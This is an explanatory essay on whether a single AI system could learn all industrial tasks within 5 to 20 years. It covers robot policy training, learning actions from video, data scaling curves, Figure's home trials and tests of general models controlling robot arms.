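# Could one AI system perform all industrial tasks within 5 to 20 years, and what evidence would settle it?

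## The claim, its argument and the terms it needs

Industrial robots have welded car bodies and stacked pallets for more than half a century, most of them by repeating motions that an engineer programmed for one job on one line. In recent years companies and researchers have tried another method, borrowed from the language models behind chatbots. They train one large neural network on many kinds of data so that it learns the motions itself. This work has led to a forecast that one general system, trained on very large amounts of video and text and then refined by trial and error in simulation and later on real machines, will be able to do every task in industry within about 5 to 20 years.

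An industrial task here is a piece of work needed to extract, make, move, install or repair physical goods, including the planning and engineering behind it. Examples include drilling a blast hole and designing the layout of an electrical substation.

Parts of the forecast come from people who build robot software. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence, a company that trains such networks, argue that robots lack intelligence rather than hardware, and that general models can supply that intelligence. Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a more demanding version of the forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks it more likely than not that within 10 years AI systems could run their own mines, power plants and chip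 factories with no human labour. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, puts the chance of that within 20 years below 10%.

### The training recipe, on one cable

Engineers call a task contact-rich when its outcome depends on forces between touching parts. For example, a robot arm plugging a cable into a battery pack on an assembly line must pick up the cable, which bends unpredictably, line up the plug with the socket and push until a latch clicks.

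The robot needs a **policy**, a rule that turns what it senses into its next action. Many times a second, the policy takes in camera images, joint angles and perhaps a written instruction, and outputs a small movement. The policy is written π(a | o), the probability of choosing action *a* given observation *o*. It is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

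**Pretraining** is the stage in which the network learns from a large general dataset, before anyone adapts it to a particular job. From video and text it can learn that plugs go into sockets, that cables sag, and what "high-voltage connector" means. It still has to learn the motor commands for this particular arm, because a video of a mechanic's hand shows where the hand went but not how hard it pushed.

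The usual way to teach it that is **imitation**. An operator steers the arm through a few hundred insertions while a computer records each observation and the operator's action. Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log π(a | o) over all the recorded pairs. The trained arm moves much as the operator did until something goes slightly wrong. If the plug lands two millimetres to the left and jams against the rim, for example, the arm's next movement is close to a guess, because the operator hardly ever jammed the plug and the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A bad guess then leads to a situation even less like those in the recordings.

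**Reinforcement learning** deals with the jam by letting the robot try for itself. Each attempt earns a score, for instance 1 if the latch clicks and a tester measures current through the connection, and 0 otherwise. Training strengthens the actions that led to higher scores. Formally, it raises the expected value of the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early success worth more than late success. Over many attempts, the robot may find that a small wiggle frees a jammed plug, even though no operator showed it one. Imitation comes first because it brings the policy close enough to success for trial and error to work. An arm that started from random movements might flail for weeks without hitting the socket, leaving no successful actions to strengthen.

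Real attempts are slow and wear out plugs, so engineers run many attempts in simulation, where thousands of virtual arms can practise at once. If the simulator gets the friction or the stiffness of the cable wrong, the trained policy will do worse on the real line than it did in simulation. Roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap.

A **world model** is a simulator that a network learns instead of engineers programming it. The network predicts what comes next, usually as video, from the present scene and an action. Given an image of the plug resting against the socket and the command "push forward three millimetres", it generates the frames that should follow. The policy can practise in the model if engineers feed each prediction back in as the next starting point. The robot can also use the model to compare several pushes before making one. A model that predicts only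 images may miss what a camera cannot show, such as the strain on a bent pin.

### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for the forecast comes down to five premises and a conclusion.

1. Video and text contain how people do physical work: recordings show the movements, and manuals explain the reasons for them.
2. A model that learns to imitate this material ends up with a policy close to what a person would do in a similar situation.
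3. Reinforcement learning corrects the errors that remain, such as gripping too hard, and needs to change the policy only a little to do so.
4. Industrial tasks share common strategies, so skill gained on some of them transfers to others that were not in the training data.
5. Industrial tasks give objective and quick feedback, so reinforcement learning has a score to work with in nearly every case.

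Therefore one system can learn them all.

If imitation and correction work as described, they produce a robot that can plug in cables but not one that can also repair the press next door. The claim that one system could perform all industrial tasks depends on the shared strategies and the feedback, and the public argument is weakest for those two premises.

The fullest public statement of the case is in the comments under Paul Christiano's *Self-driving car bets* (2023). Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had just lost a string of even-odds bets that driverless ride-hailing would reach ten American cities by July 2023. In the post, he gave roughly a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of arbitrary human experts. A commenter who had spent several years working on software for self-driving cars replied at length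 that this was the wrong thing to look for. Another participant calls him Gerald. He is probably Gerald Monroe, who makes similar arguments in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, but nothing in the thread confirms the surname.

The engineer's central idea is "criticality", a term from nuclear physics for the point at which a reaction sustains itself. An AI system is critical in his sense when it produces more than it uses, so it keeps growing until something runs out. He distinguishes four kinds of criticality.

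| Kind of criticality | Condition | What ends the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Each advance draws more money into AI than the industry spent over the same period | Investors run out of money or prefer other fields |
| Economic | AI services earn more than their full costs, including research and liability | No tasks remain that AI does more cheaply than people |
| Physical | Robots under AI control do most of the labour of making more chips and robots, from mining to maintenance | The supply of people for the tasks that remain |
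| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | A system can learn by itself any task with clear, objective feedback | Usable raw materials in the solar system |

The AGI row is the closest to the forecast about industry, and the engineer relies mainly on feedback to make his argument. An installed solar panel either produces power in sunlight or doesn't. Testers can count how often a robot built to a known design completes its tasks and compare that with its predecessors. They can measure a changed chip design's speed, power use and error rate, and check its parts separately, down to single transistors. He contrasts these cases with a lawyer who argues one case before a jury every six months and can learn little from the verdict, since so much else influenced it. He claims that more than 99% of the subproblems in building robots and computers are measurable, but he supports that figure with examples,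 not a count.

Another participant in the thread objected that court cases also have objective outcomes, plus a huge historical record to learn from, while a new chip architecture can take a long time to build and verify. That seems right, and it shows that feedback can be objective without being quick, a distinction often missing from the argument. A tester can confirm within a second that current flows through the cable. Whether a half-seated latch will shake loose after two winters on the road is just as objective, but the manufacturer finds out through a warranty claim. The engineer concedes that delayed feedback slows learning, but the thread does not establish how much of industry has this problem.

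His version also requires less of the machines than the forecast does. They may be well below human level in many areas, use grippers built for a single job, drop parts and ruin whole batches of material, as long as the system as a whole produces more than it consumes. On this view, the system need not match the top 0.1% of experts, because automating the work of the other 90% or so of people would matter far more. His scenario is therefore easier to reach, but reaching it would not show that one system can do every task, or do it well.

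He lists what would have to happen for the full form to arrive before 2033. Someone would have to train a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many uses) on all the video of people handling objects that they could license. The software would have to run in real time on many kinds of robots and sensors. Thousands of companies would have to contribute to a common pool under something like an app-store licence, up from the three or so he saw contributing at the time. There could be no hard legal obstacles. Whenever a robot encountered something surprising, a large simulation would have to expand automatically to cover it.

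He concludes from this list that the full form will probably not come before 2033, though one of the lesser kinds might. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole.

After other readers asked for figures, the engineer added to his comment a 90% chance of "criticality" by July 2033. The remaining 10% covers the financial risks that investors lose patience or AI revenue stops growing. He also held that the investment kind of criticality had already begun. The 90% is therefore not an estimate of the chance that robots will be able to do all industrial work by 2033, which the same comment calls unlikely, and applying it to 2046 would also be a mistake.

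Cotra gives a better reason than the engineer does to expect a single system. She points out that in intellectual work, people automated the easy tasks separately, starting with arithmetic and later chess. Then coding, conversation, essay writing and answering history questions came more or less together, from training on a very broad range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same path, with welding robots and self-driving cars as the early, specialised stage. The analogy is reasonable, but language models had a vast written record to learn from, so it depends on the premise about video, which is that physical work has left an equivalent record.

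### Four ways to read it

How soon the forecast could come true depends heavily on what it says, and its supporters slide between several versions.

One ambiguity is whether the system must do the work or only plan it. Monroe, on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks a restricted model could feasibly design a medium-sized airliner to a specification, or an entire chip in one step. Neither task includes building the product. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway state in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Lee, the sceptic of the pair, thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people can. On his view, the date could therefore shift by at least ten years depending on whether the AI must do the physical work itself.

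"One system" is just as vague. It might mean one set of weights, a collection of separately trained models behind a common interface, or one body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes the chief executive of Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, who sees a choice between millions of types of robot for unique tasks and a single humanoid for millions of tasks. That choice concerns hardware, not the number of models, since one set of weights could drive cranes, lathes and humanoids, and one humanoid could switch between a dozen unrelated models. The engineer's app store, with its thousands of contributors, looks more like a collection, so even the fullest argument for the forecast isn't clearly about one model.

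The difference between every task and nearly every task matters because any work that still needs people limits output. If people must still do a share *h* of the labour behind each unit of output, and the number of workers is fixed, then output can grow to at most 1/*h* times what people alone could produce. At the engineer's illustrative 5%, the limit is twenty times, reached when everyone able to work is busy with the remaining tasks. Those tasks are also scattered. Lee observes that if a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that a robot cannot do, that person has to be at that mine. A twentyfold increase would transform the world economy, but the forecast would still be false as stated because some tasks would still need people.

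Finally, a system may be able to do a task without doing it more cheaply than people or simpler machines. Lee notes that a cheap fixed robot can often do 90% of a job if a person places the box of parts beside it, so a general robot would earn little there. The forecast is about ability. Cost and adoption affect it only through learning, because robots working in factories produce data that unused robots do not.

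A related definition makes some of these choices explicit. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch defined a "fully general tech company" as one that could become a world leader in essentially any industry sector with around one year of effort, if its board and chief executive chose to. A company that could do this but chose not to would still qualify. In 2021 he had predicted that the first would appear between 2030 and 2035, and in April 2022 he moved the range to between 2027 and 2033. These dates overlap with the early part of the 5-to-20-year window, but his forecast doesn't directly support the claim because it is about a company, including its engineers, technicians and managers, which could enter the mining business by hiring miners. His definition demands more than the claim does by requiring world leadership, but much less in the respect that matters here, because people can do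 the work. Its allowance of time to prepare is useful, since workers and firms need time to learn a new trade.

The claim, in testable form, is that by some date between the end of 2031 and the end of 2046, one trained model with a single set of weights will be able to plan and carry out every industrial task about as reliably as trained workers do, regardless of cost. The model may act through any suitable machines, use ordinary software, and practise a new task for a limited time first. People may still set its goals and grant its permits. If a person still has to step in regularly to rescue the robot during a task, the model cannot yet do that task. A set of separately trained models that together cover all of industry would be a different and weaker achievement.

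## Learning physical work from video and text

The forecast's first premise is that recordings and manuals contain the know-how for physical work. In pretraining, a network repeatedly predicts a missing piece of its data, such as the next token (a word or part of a word) in text, or the next few frames of a video or a compressed summary of them. The data already contain the right answers, so nobody has to add labels, and engineers can use as much video and text as they can collect.

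Text is good for learning goals, names and the order of steps. A network that predicts the text of a battery manual well must keep track of which cable goes where and what the technician disconnects first. Recent robot systems use text this way. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a planner built on a vision-language model (a network pretrained on images and text). The planner checks the scene about twice a second, gives the network that moves the arm a short instruction, such as "pick up the red bottle", and determines when that step is finished.

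Video shows what happens between the steps that text describes. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *mimic-video* that networks pretrained on still images and text don't learn how objects move, bend and react to a push, so they have to learn all of that from robot demonstrations, the most expensive data in the field. A network pretrained on video already knows some of it before training on demonstrations.

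### What the camera leaves out

The main thing missing from video is force. When a mechanic presses a jammed plug against the rim of its socket, the frames look the same at 5 newtons as at 30, unless something visibly moves or bends, such as the cable. The mechanic's fingers also tend to hide the point of contact from the camera, and the mechanic detects the click of the latch mostly by feel.

Ordinary video records neither touch nor the view from a robot's palm. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has added hardware to capture both. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with touch sensors and palm cameras, and credits them with manipulation that wasn't possible before, such as picking out single pills.

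Even the visible motion has to be adapted for a robot, because a hand has five fingers and many factory grippers have two. Video may also be a patchy record of the physical trades. Videos of cooking and cleaning are common online, but hardly anyone films the relining of a furnace from the worker's point of view.

### Getting actions back out of video

Researchers have four main ways to supply the missing actions. They differ in where the action labels come from and how much robot data they still need.

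**Inferring the action between frames.** Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Video PreTraining* (2022) how far this can go in the computer game Minecraft. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software logged every key press and mouse movement. On these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that estimates the action at time *t* from the frames on both sides of it:

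p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T), with *t* somewhere between 1 and *T*.

Working out which action a player took is much easier than choosing one, because the network is also given what happens next. If a new tool appears in the player's inventory, the player must have just clicked to make it. The team then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video, 35 times as much video as they had paid for, and trained a policy to imitate those labels. After further training with reinforcement learning, the policy made a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, in about 2.5% of ten-minute games.

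Minecraft suits the method unusually well because it has three features that workshops lack: every player has the same keyboard, nearly every key press has a visible effect, and it doesn't matter how hard a player presses.

**Latent actions.** Here the network makes up its own code for whatever changed between two frames. Let zₜ be a compressed version of frame *t*. One network produces a short code from two neighbouring frames, and another tries to rebuild the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

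ℓₜ = q(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, ℓₜ)

Training minimises the squared difference between ẑₜ₊₁ and the real zₜ₊₁. Zhang and colleagues also use the code in reverse, to recover the earlier frame from the later one. Because the code ℓ is far smaller than z, it cannot copy the picture and has to encode the change between frames. Engineers can use this method on any video, without action labels, and then use a smaller set of robot recordings to connect the codes to motor commands.

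However, "whatever changed" includes a colleague walking past and the wobble of a head-mounted camera. A small code pushes the network to keep the important changes, but the network cannot distinguish the changes the person caused from the others.

**Predicting video and action together.** A video-action model learns what the scene will look like next and which action leads there. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a whole sequence as a product over time steps, each with two factors:

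p(zₜ₊₁ | z≤ₜ, a<ₜ) × p(aₜ | z≤ₜ, a<ₜ, zₜ₊₁)

The left factor predicts the next picture from everything so far. The right factor, which is inverse dynamics again, finds the action that would produce that picture. Internet video alone can train the left factor, but the right factor normally needs robot data.

Pai and colleagues' mimic-video keeps the two apart. It takes an existing video model with 2 billion weights, adapts it lightly to robot footage, freezes it, and trains a small action decoder on top. One cycle of control goes like this:

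1. The video model receives the last five frames and the instruction, with random noise in place of the future frames.
2. It starts turning the noise into a prediction and stops early, by default after a single pass.
3. The decoder reads the video model's internal activations and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short run of motor commands.
4. The robot carries them out, and the cycle starts again from new frames.

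Stopping early makes the method fast enough for real-time control because the robot never waits for a finished video. The team reports that the method needed a tenth as much robot data as a comparable policy built on a vision-language model.

In their most informative experiment, they replaced the model's prediction with the actual future frames from an expert's recording of the task, and the decoder's success rate rose to nearly 100%. They conclude that control "effectively reduces to visual prediction", so better video models should yield better robots. That is a fair reading for tasks in which a picture of the next second is enough to determine what the arm should do. A picture isn't enough for the jammed plug, because many different forces are compatible with the right one.

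The approach can also produce training data. In *DreamGen* (2025), Jang, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA adapted a video model to footage of one humanoid robot, then used it to generate clips of that robot doing things it had never done. They labelled the clips using inverse dynamics or latent actions and trained a policy on them. Their real recordings covered only picking up and placing objects in a single room. The generated clips raised the policy's success rate from about 11% to 43% on new kinds of action, such as pouring, and from 0% to about 29% in unfamiliar rooms.

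By 2026 several groups were training video and action in one network. DreamZero, another NVIDIA model, generates both in a single stream. Zhang and colleagues argue that DreamZero and similar models should not be built on video generators designed to produce attractive footage. They say such generators store appearance in more detail than motion, run slowly, and learn about actions only from costly robot data. Their own model, LingBot-VA 2.0, learns latent actions from web video from the start. They report that it learns new tasks from 10 to 15 demonstrations and can issue up to 225 commands per second. These results come from the developers' own tests, and providing 10 to 15 demonstrations for every industrial task would still take a great deal of work.

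**Measuring the action while filming.** The most direct solution is to record the motion when it happens. Chi, Xu and colleagues did this in *Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024) by giving people a hand-held gripper with a camera on it. Software works out the gripper's position and orientation, Tₜ, in every frame. The action is then the movement from one frame to the next plus the gripper's opening *w*:

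aₜ = (Tₜ⁻¹Tₜ₊₁, wₜ₊₁)

A robot with the same gripper can copy this almost directly. For bare hands, tracking software estimates the position xᵢ of each fingertip, and a computer looks for the robot joint angles θ that bring the robot's fingertips closest to those points by minimising Σᵢ ‖FKᵢ(θ) − xᵢ‖², where FKᵢ(θ) is the position of the robot's fingertip *i* at those angles. People can collect such data anywhere, at their normal working speed and without a robot. The data don't include forces unless the device has sensors for them.

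Walking is easier to learn from video than gripping. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that its humanoid learned to follow conversational instructions to navigate homes, using human video and no robot data. The policy's output was a velocity across the floor and a rate of turn. A camera on a person's head records both as the person moves, but no comparable record exists for a grip.

### LeCun's case for video

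Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for longer than most that machines must learn about the world from video. His favourite calculation compares a language model with a small child. A large model's training text comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in

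16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

Four years of seeing provide as much data as a person could read in several hundred thousand years. LeCun concludes that text carries too little information to teach a machine physics.

The comparison shows that video is plentiful, but it is much weaker evidence of how useful each byte is, since most frames nearly repeat the one before. A four-year-old has also spent those hours grabbing, dropping and chewing things. The comparison leaves out touch and action, so it can't show that watching is enough.

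LeCun also objects to training networks to predict pixels. Nobody can predict how every leaf on a tree will move, he argues, and a network trained to do so will waste its capacity. He wants networks to predict an abstract summary of the scene that leaves out unpredictable details. Assran, Bardes and colleagues, a Meta group that included LeCun, tested this approach in *V-JEPA 2* (2025).

They pretrained a network with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video, having it fill in the summaries of hidden parts of each clip. Then they added a predictor that also takes the robot's actions as input, and trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This made it a world model, and the arm uses it to plan. Given a photograph of the goal with summary z_g, the computer looks for the actions that minimise

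‖P(a₁, …, a_T; zₖ, sₖ) − z_g‖₁,

where zₖ summarises the current image, sₖ is the position of the arm and P predicts the summary that the actions would lead to. The computer tries many random sequences, keeps the best ones, and samples again around them. The arm then makes only the first move before planning afresh.

The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. The arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for 62 hours of robot data, and probably the clearest evidence that a network can learn something useful to a robot from video. The tasks were simple, however, and the researchers supplied photographs of intermediate goals for pick-and-place. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, and performance depended on camera position. Goal photographs are hard to use for a task such as engaging a latch,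 because a fully engaged latch looks almost the same from outside as a nearly engaged one.

### Does more data keep helping?

A forecast to 2046 requires some assurance that adding data will keep improving robots, beyond one good result. Language-model developers found that prediction error falls smoothly as training data grow, which let them estimate the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it. Robotics companies have been looking for the same pattern in robot training.

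Generalist, a robotics start-up, reported one in *GEN-0* (2025). It had trained models on 270,000 hours of real manipulation from homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding about 10,000 hours a week. After pretraining on different amounts of data, it adapted the models to a range of tasks and measured how badly they predicted the next action in recordings they had not seen. The error followed a power law,

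L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

in which *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Each doubling of the data divides the error by the same factor, 2^α. Size mattered as well. Models with about 1 billion weights stopped absorbing new data at some point, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving.

In *EgoScale* (2026), Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA looked for a similar curve using 20,854 hours of first-person video of people, with hand movements extracted as action labels. Error fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours. After a short additional training stage on matched human and robot recordings, a robot with a many-jointed hand had an average success rate 54% higher than it did without the human video. The trend must eventually flatten, because error can't fall below zero, but the data do not show where.

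A bigger problem is that both curves measure prediction error, not whether the robot completes the task, such as inserting a plug. Two policies can have nearly the same average error even if one makes its mistakes while moving through free air and the other makes them in the last two millimetres of insertion, where they are more likely to make the task fail. Zheng and colleagues did find that lower error went with better results on the real robot in the tasks they tried. Researchers would need to show the same for insertion, cutting or threading before using these curves to predict when robots will acquire industrial skills.

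### Thirty homes

Figure has run the largest test so far of whether human video helps a robot perform better in places it has never been. On 17 September 2026, its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its humanoid to work in them without new training. He linked to Figure's account, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. The company designed, ran and scored the test itself, and the results have not been independently peer reviewed, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes.

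The robot had three jobs. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) gives the rules, which Figure fixed beforehand:

- Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each toy.
- Fold towels so that the four corners nearly meet, within an inch, in at most three minutes for each towel.
- Make a bed, with the pillows and both corners of the duvet in the top third and the cover smooth.

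A run counted as a failure if it succeeded only partly or if a person stepped in for safety. Each job used one fixed version of the network in all the homes. "Zero-shot" in Figure's title means that the homes and objects were new to the network, which had already trained on the same three jobs elsewhere.

To measure what human video contributed, Figure trained two policies on the same task data with the same architecture and settings. One started from random weights, and the other from a network already trained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Evaluators scored the trials without knowing which policy was running. The policy with Index succeeded in 56% of trials and the one without it in 9%. In *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, Alexander Levi of Kommersant reports 237 successes in 420 trials for the policy with Index and a success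 rate of 8.3% for the one without it.

The robot's success rate was 67% for beds, 62% for towels and 40% for toys, according to NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*. The toy figure is low partly because an attempt counts as a success only if all 14 toys end up in the basket. If each toy has the same independent chance of getting there, a 40% success rate implies about 94% per toy (0.94¹⁴ ≈ 0.4).

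The gap between 56% and 9% is much too wide to be luck, and the experimental design is better than most in the field. But the comparison policy was a weak baseline because it had no pretraining of any kind, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a vision-language model. A comparison with that starting point, or with the same money spent on robot demonstrations, would show whether human video is the best source of general skill. This one shows that pretraining on human video is far better than no pretraining. The tasks also involve objects that are soft or tolerate small errors, such as towels, which don't jam if the robot is two millimetres off. Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

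### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, thinks the enthusiasts underestimate how much data they lack. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) he points out that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text behind a large language model. Round numbers give the same order of magnitude. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, gets through 126 million words a year:

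11,000,000,000,000 / 126,000,000 ≈ 87,000 years.

Physical Intelligence, by comparison, trained its first general policy on about 10,000 hours of robot data, a little over one year.

The sum depends on some generous assumptions. It treats an hour of reading as equivalent to an hour of robot motion, though nobody has established how the two compare. It assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot does. It also leaves out what the robot has already learned from text and video, which is what V-JEPA 2 and Helix 2.5 were meant to test.

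Those who disagree with Goldberg mostly want to change what counts as data. The table shows how long various sources would take to record 100,000 years of data at a constant rate. The Index figure comes from Levi, who reports that the collection grows by about 35 minutes of video every second and has more than 86,000 active contributors a week. This is plausible, since it works out at around 35 minutes per contributor per day. The YouTube figure uses the company's often-quoted rate of 500 hours a minute. The 10,000-robot fleet is hypothetical, and the last row uses the International Federation of Robotics' count of five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, as reported by Market Business News.

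| Source | Years of recording added each year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist's collection in late 2025 | 60 | 1,700 years |
| Figure's Index | 2,100 | 48 years |
| 10,000 robots, each working half the time | 5,000 | 20 years |
| Uploads to YouTube | 30,000 | About 3 years |
| All industrial robots, each working half the time | 2.5 million | 2 weeks |

On this arithmetic, video and working robots can close the gap in hours well within the forecast's window, but hours alone are not enough. The last row shows that the world's existing industrial robots would already have closed the gap in two weeks if only hours mattered. They haven't, because a welding arm that repeats one path ten million times provides data about only that path. YouTube is far more varied, but most of it has little to do with handling things. A general robot needs data from varied physical work,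 with a record of the actions taken, and no one has a good estimate of how many hours of that would be enough.

To close the gap, Goldberg wants companies to use conventional engineering, with its explicit models of geometry and motion, to build robots that are useful now, and then to learn from the data those robots produce. Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, also expects working robots to supply the data, though he has much more faith in learning. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he says he thinks less about when the problem will be solved than about when the "flywheel" will start, with robots becoming useful enough to sell, collecting experience on the job, and improving from it. He thought it could start very soon, and sooner still for a narrowly defined job. But a robot doing a narrow job would collect narrow data, which is the same problem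 the welding arm has.

### Levine against substitutes

Levine argues in *Sporks of AGI* (2025) that doing without robot data is a mistake, even though they are expensive. He compares substitutes such as simulation, human video and hand-held grippers to a spork, which is meant to work as both a spoon and a fork but isn't much good as either.

When engineers train a network on many human videos and a few robot recordings, they hope it will learn one skill that covers both. Levine argues that a network that can tell a human hand from a steel gripper can instead learn a separate rule for each, and training on hands then need not improve the gripper rule. A more capable network tells them apart more easily, which reduces the overlap the method relies on. Engineers can try to hide the difference, for example by painting out the hands or restricting what the network sees, but this removes information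 and some of the ability to generalise that made a large network attractive. Levine therefore wants substitutes such as human video to supplement a large body of real robot data, not replace it.

Readers pushed back in the comments under Levine's essay. One responded to his tennis analogy by noting that players build most of their skill in drills before facing real opponents, so the useful question is how much real play they need. Another argued that a dexterous robot hand has more in common with a human hand than with a two-fingered gripper, which would make human video the better data if humanoids become the dominant design. A third doubted that hiding the difference does the damage Levine describes, and asked for an experiment that adds increasing amounts of synthetic data and checks whether performance drops.

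The evidence since then partly contradicts him. Helix 2.5 and EgoScale both gained a lot from human recordings, even though they used large networks, where the overlap should have been smallest. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at his own company, Physical Intelligence, added human video to the training of policies that had already learned from varying amounts of robot data (*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). Policies with little robot experience gained almost nothing from the video. Those that had trained on many scenes, tasks and types of robot improved substantially, and their scores roughly doubled on tests of new situations that only the human videos covered. The networks had come to represent human and robot motion in similar ways without being explicitly trained to.

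So more capable models did not separate human video from robot data, as Levine had feared they would. His practical advice still holds, though, because human video helped once the robot data were broad enough, and nobody has yet collected robot data that broad for most industrial work.

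## One general model or many specialised ones

The shortage of robot data would matter less if a model could control robots without much training on it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, raised that possibility. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as the best in the world at using computers, rather than robots, but within weeks people had connected it to robot arms and got it to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and slice cucumbers.

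OpenAI built Astra as a general model for language, images, code and reasoning, and others then connected it to a robot. A specialised robot model is trained mainly to output robot actions. The forecast requires one set of weights to do all industrial work, so it matters which kind of model controls the arm.

### Three ways to connect a model to an arm

**A general model plans and another model moves.** SayCan, a Google system from April 2022, is the best-known early example. Given a request such as "clean up the spill", it worked in a loop:

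1. A language model rated every skill in a fixed list, such as "find a rag" or "go to the spill", by how well its description fitted as the next step.
2. A second network looked at the scene and estimated each skill's chance of succeeding at that moment.
3. The computer multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill *k* with the highest product:

   p(description of *k* | request, steps so far) × p(*k* succeeds | current scene)

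4. A separately trained policy carried out that skill, and the loop began again.

The multiplication rules out steps that are sensible but impossible. Suppose a rag is inside a closed cupboard, and the language model gives 0.6 to "pick up the rag" and 0.3 to "open the cupboard". If the chances of success are 5% and 90%, the products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot opens the cupboard. Understanding Robots, a newsletter, notes that the language model's general knowledge also helped with choices such as not using a placemat as a rag. But SayCan could only choose from skills that somebody had already trained, so without a policy for plugging in a cable, it could not make the robot do that.

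Later systems divide the work in the same way but use better components. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) describes Google's Gemini Robotics as pairing a vision-language model with a smaller model for actions.

**A specialised model outputs the motions.** In 2023 Google researchers further trained a language model that could process images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The resulting model, RT-2, takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the gripper's next position and rotation. The researchers divided the range of each number into 256 steps, and the model picks a step the same way it picks a word when it writes text. Roboticists call this kind of network a vision-language-action model.

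The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion weights, ran on four chips outside the robot, and issued only one to three commands a second. Later models are smaller so that they can run faster. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion weights and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of motion. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, the largest models of this kind in wide use have about 15 billion weights, while estimates for Astra run to trillions. In its view, the small models are faster but weaker at long-range planning, and they have more trouble in new settings.

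**A general model issues the gripper positions itself.** Robocurve connected Astra to a pair of real arms this way. According to its own description in Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, Robocurve is a two-person start-up that tests robots independently of their makers. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes the procedure. At each step Astra receives the state of the arms and images from three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist. It replies with seven values for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation, and one for how far to open it. Ordinary software then solves for the joint angles that put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics.

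The planner with a separate policy is the furthest of the three designs from the forecast, because it consists of two models. A specialised model could satisfy the single-weights condition if its training were broad enough. Astra could also satisfy it, because inverse kinematics is a standard calculation, not another trained network.

### What Astra could do by late 2026

General models were still poor at controlling robot arms directly in July 2026, when *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove, the best general model fully succeeded in 5.5% of attempts. Understanding Robots compares this with 86% for MolmoAct, a specialised model. The comparison somewhat favours MolmoAct, because specialised models usually train on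 LIBERO demonstrations beforehand.

Two months later Robocurve had Astra pick up a red block and put it in a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts, compared with 8 of 20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When the task was to press a round puzzle piece into its matching slot, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20. Huxiu reports that in many of the failures Astra found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it to the slot, but could not get it in.

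Twenty attempts are too few to measure Astra's success rates precisely. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* recommends reporting such results with a Clopper-Pearson interval, the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. At the usual 95% level, that range is about 75% to nearly 100% for 19 successes out of 20, and about 1% to 32% for 2 out of 20. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two tasks is real. It is also the difference that matters most for industry, where putting a part into a container is often the easy step before fitting it to something.

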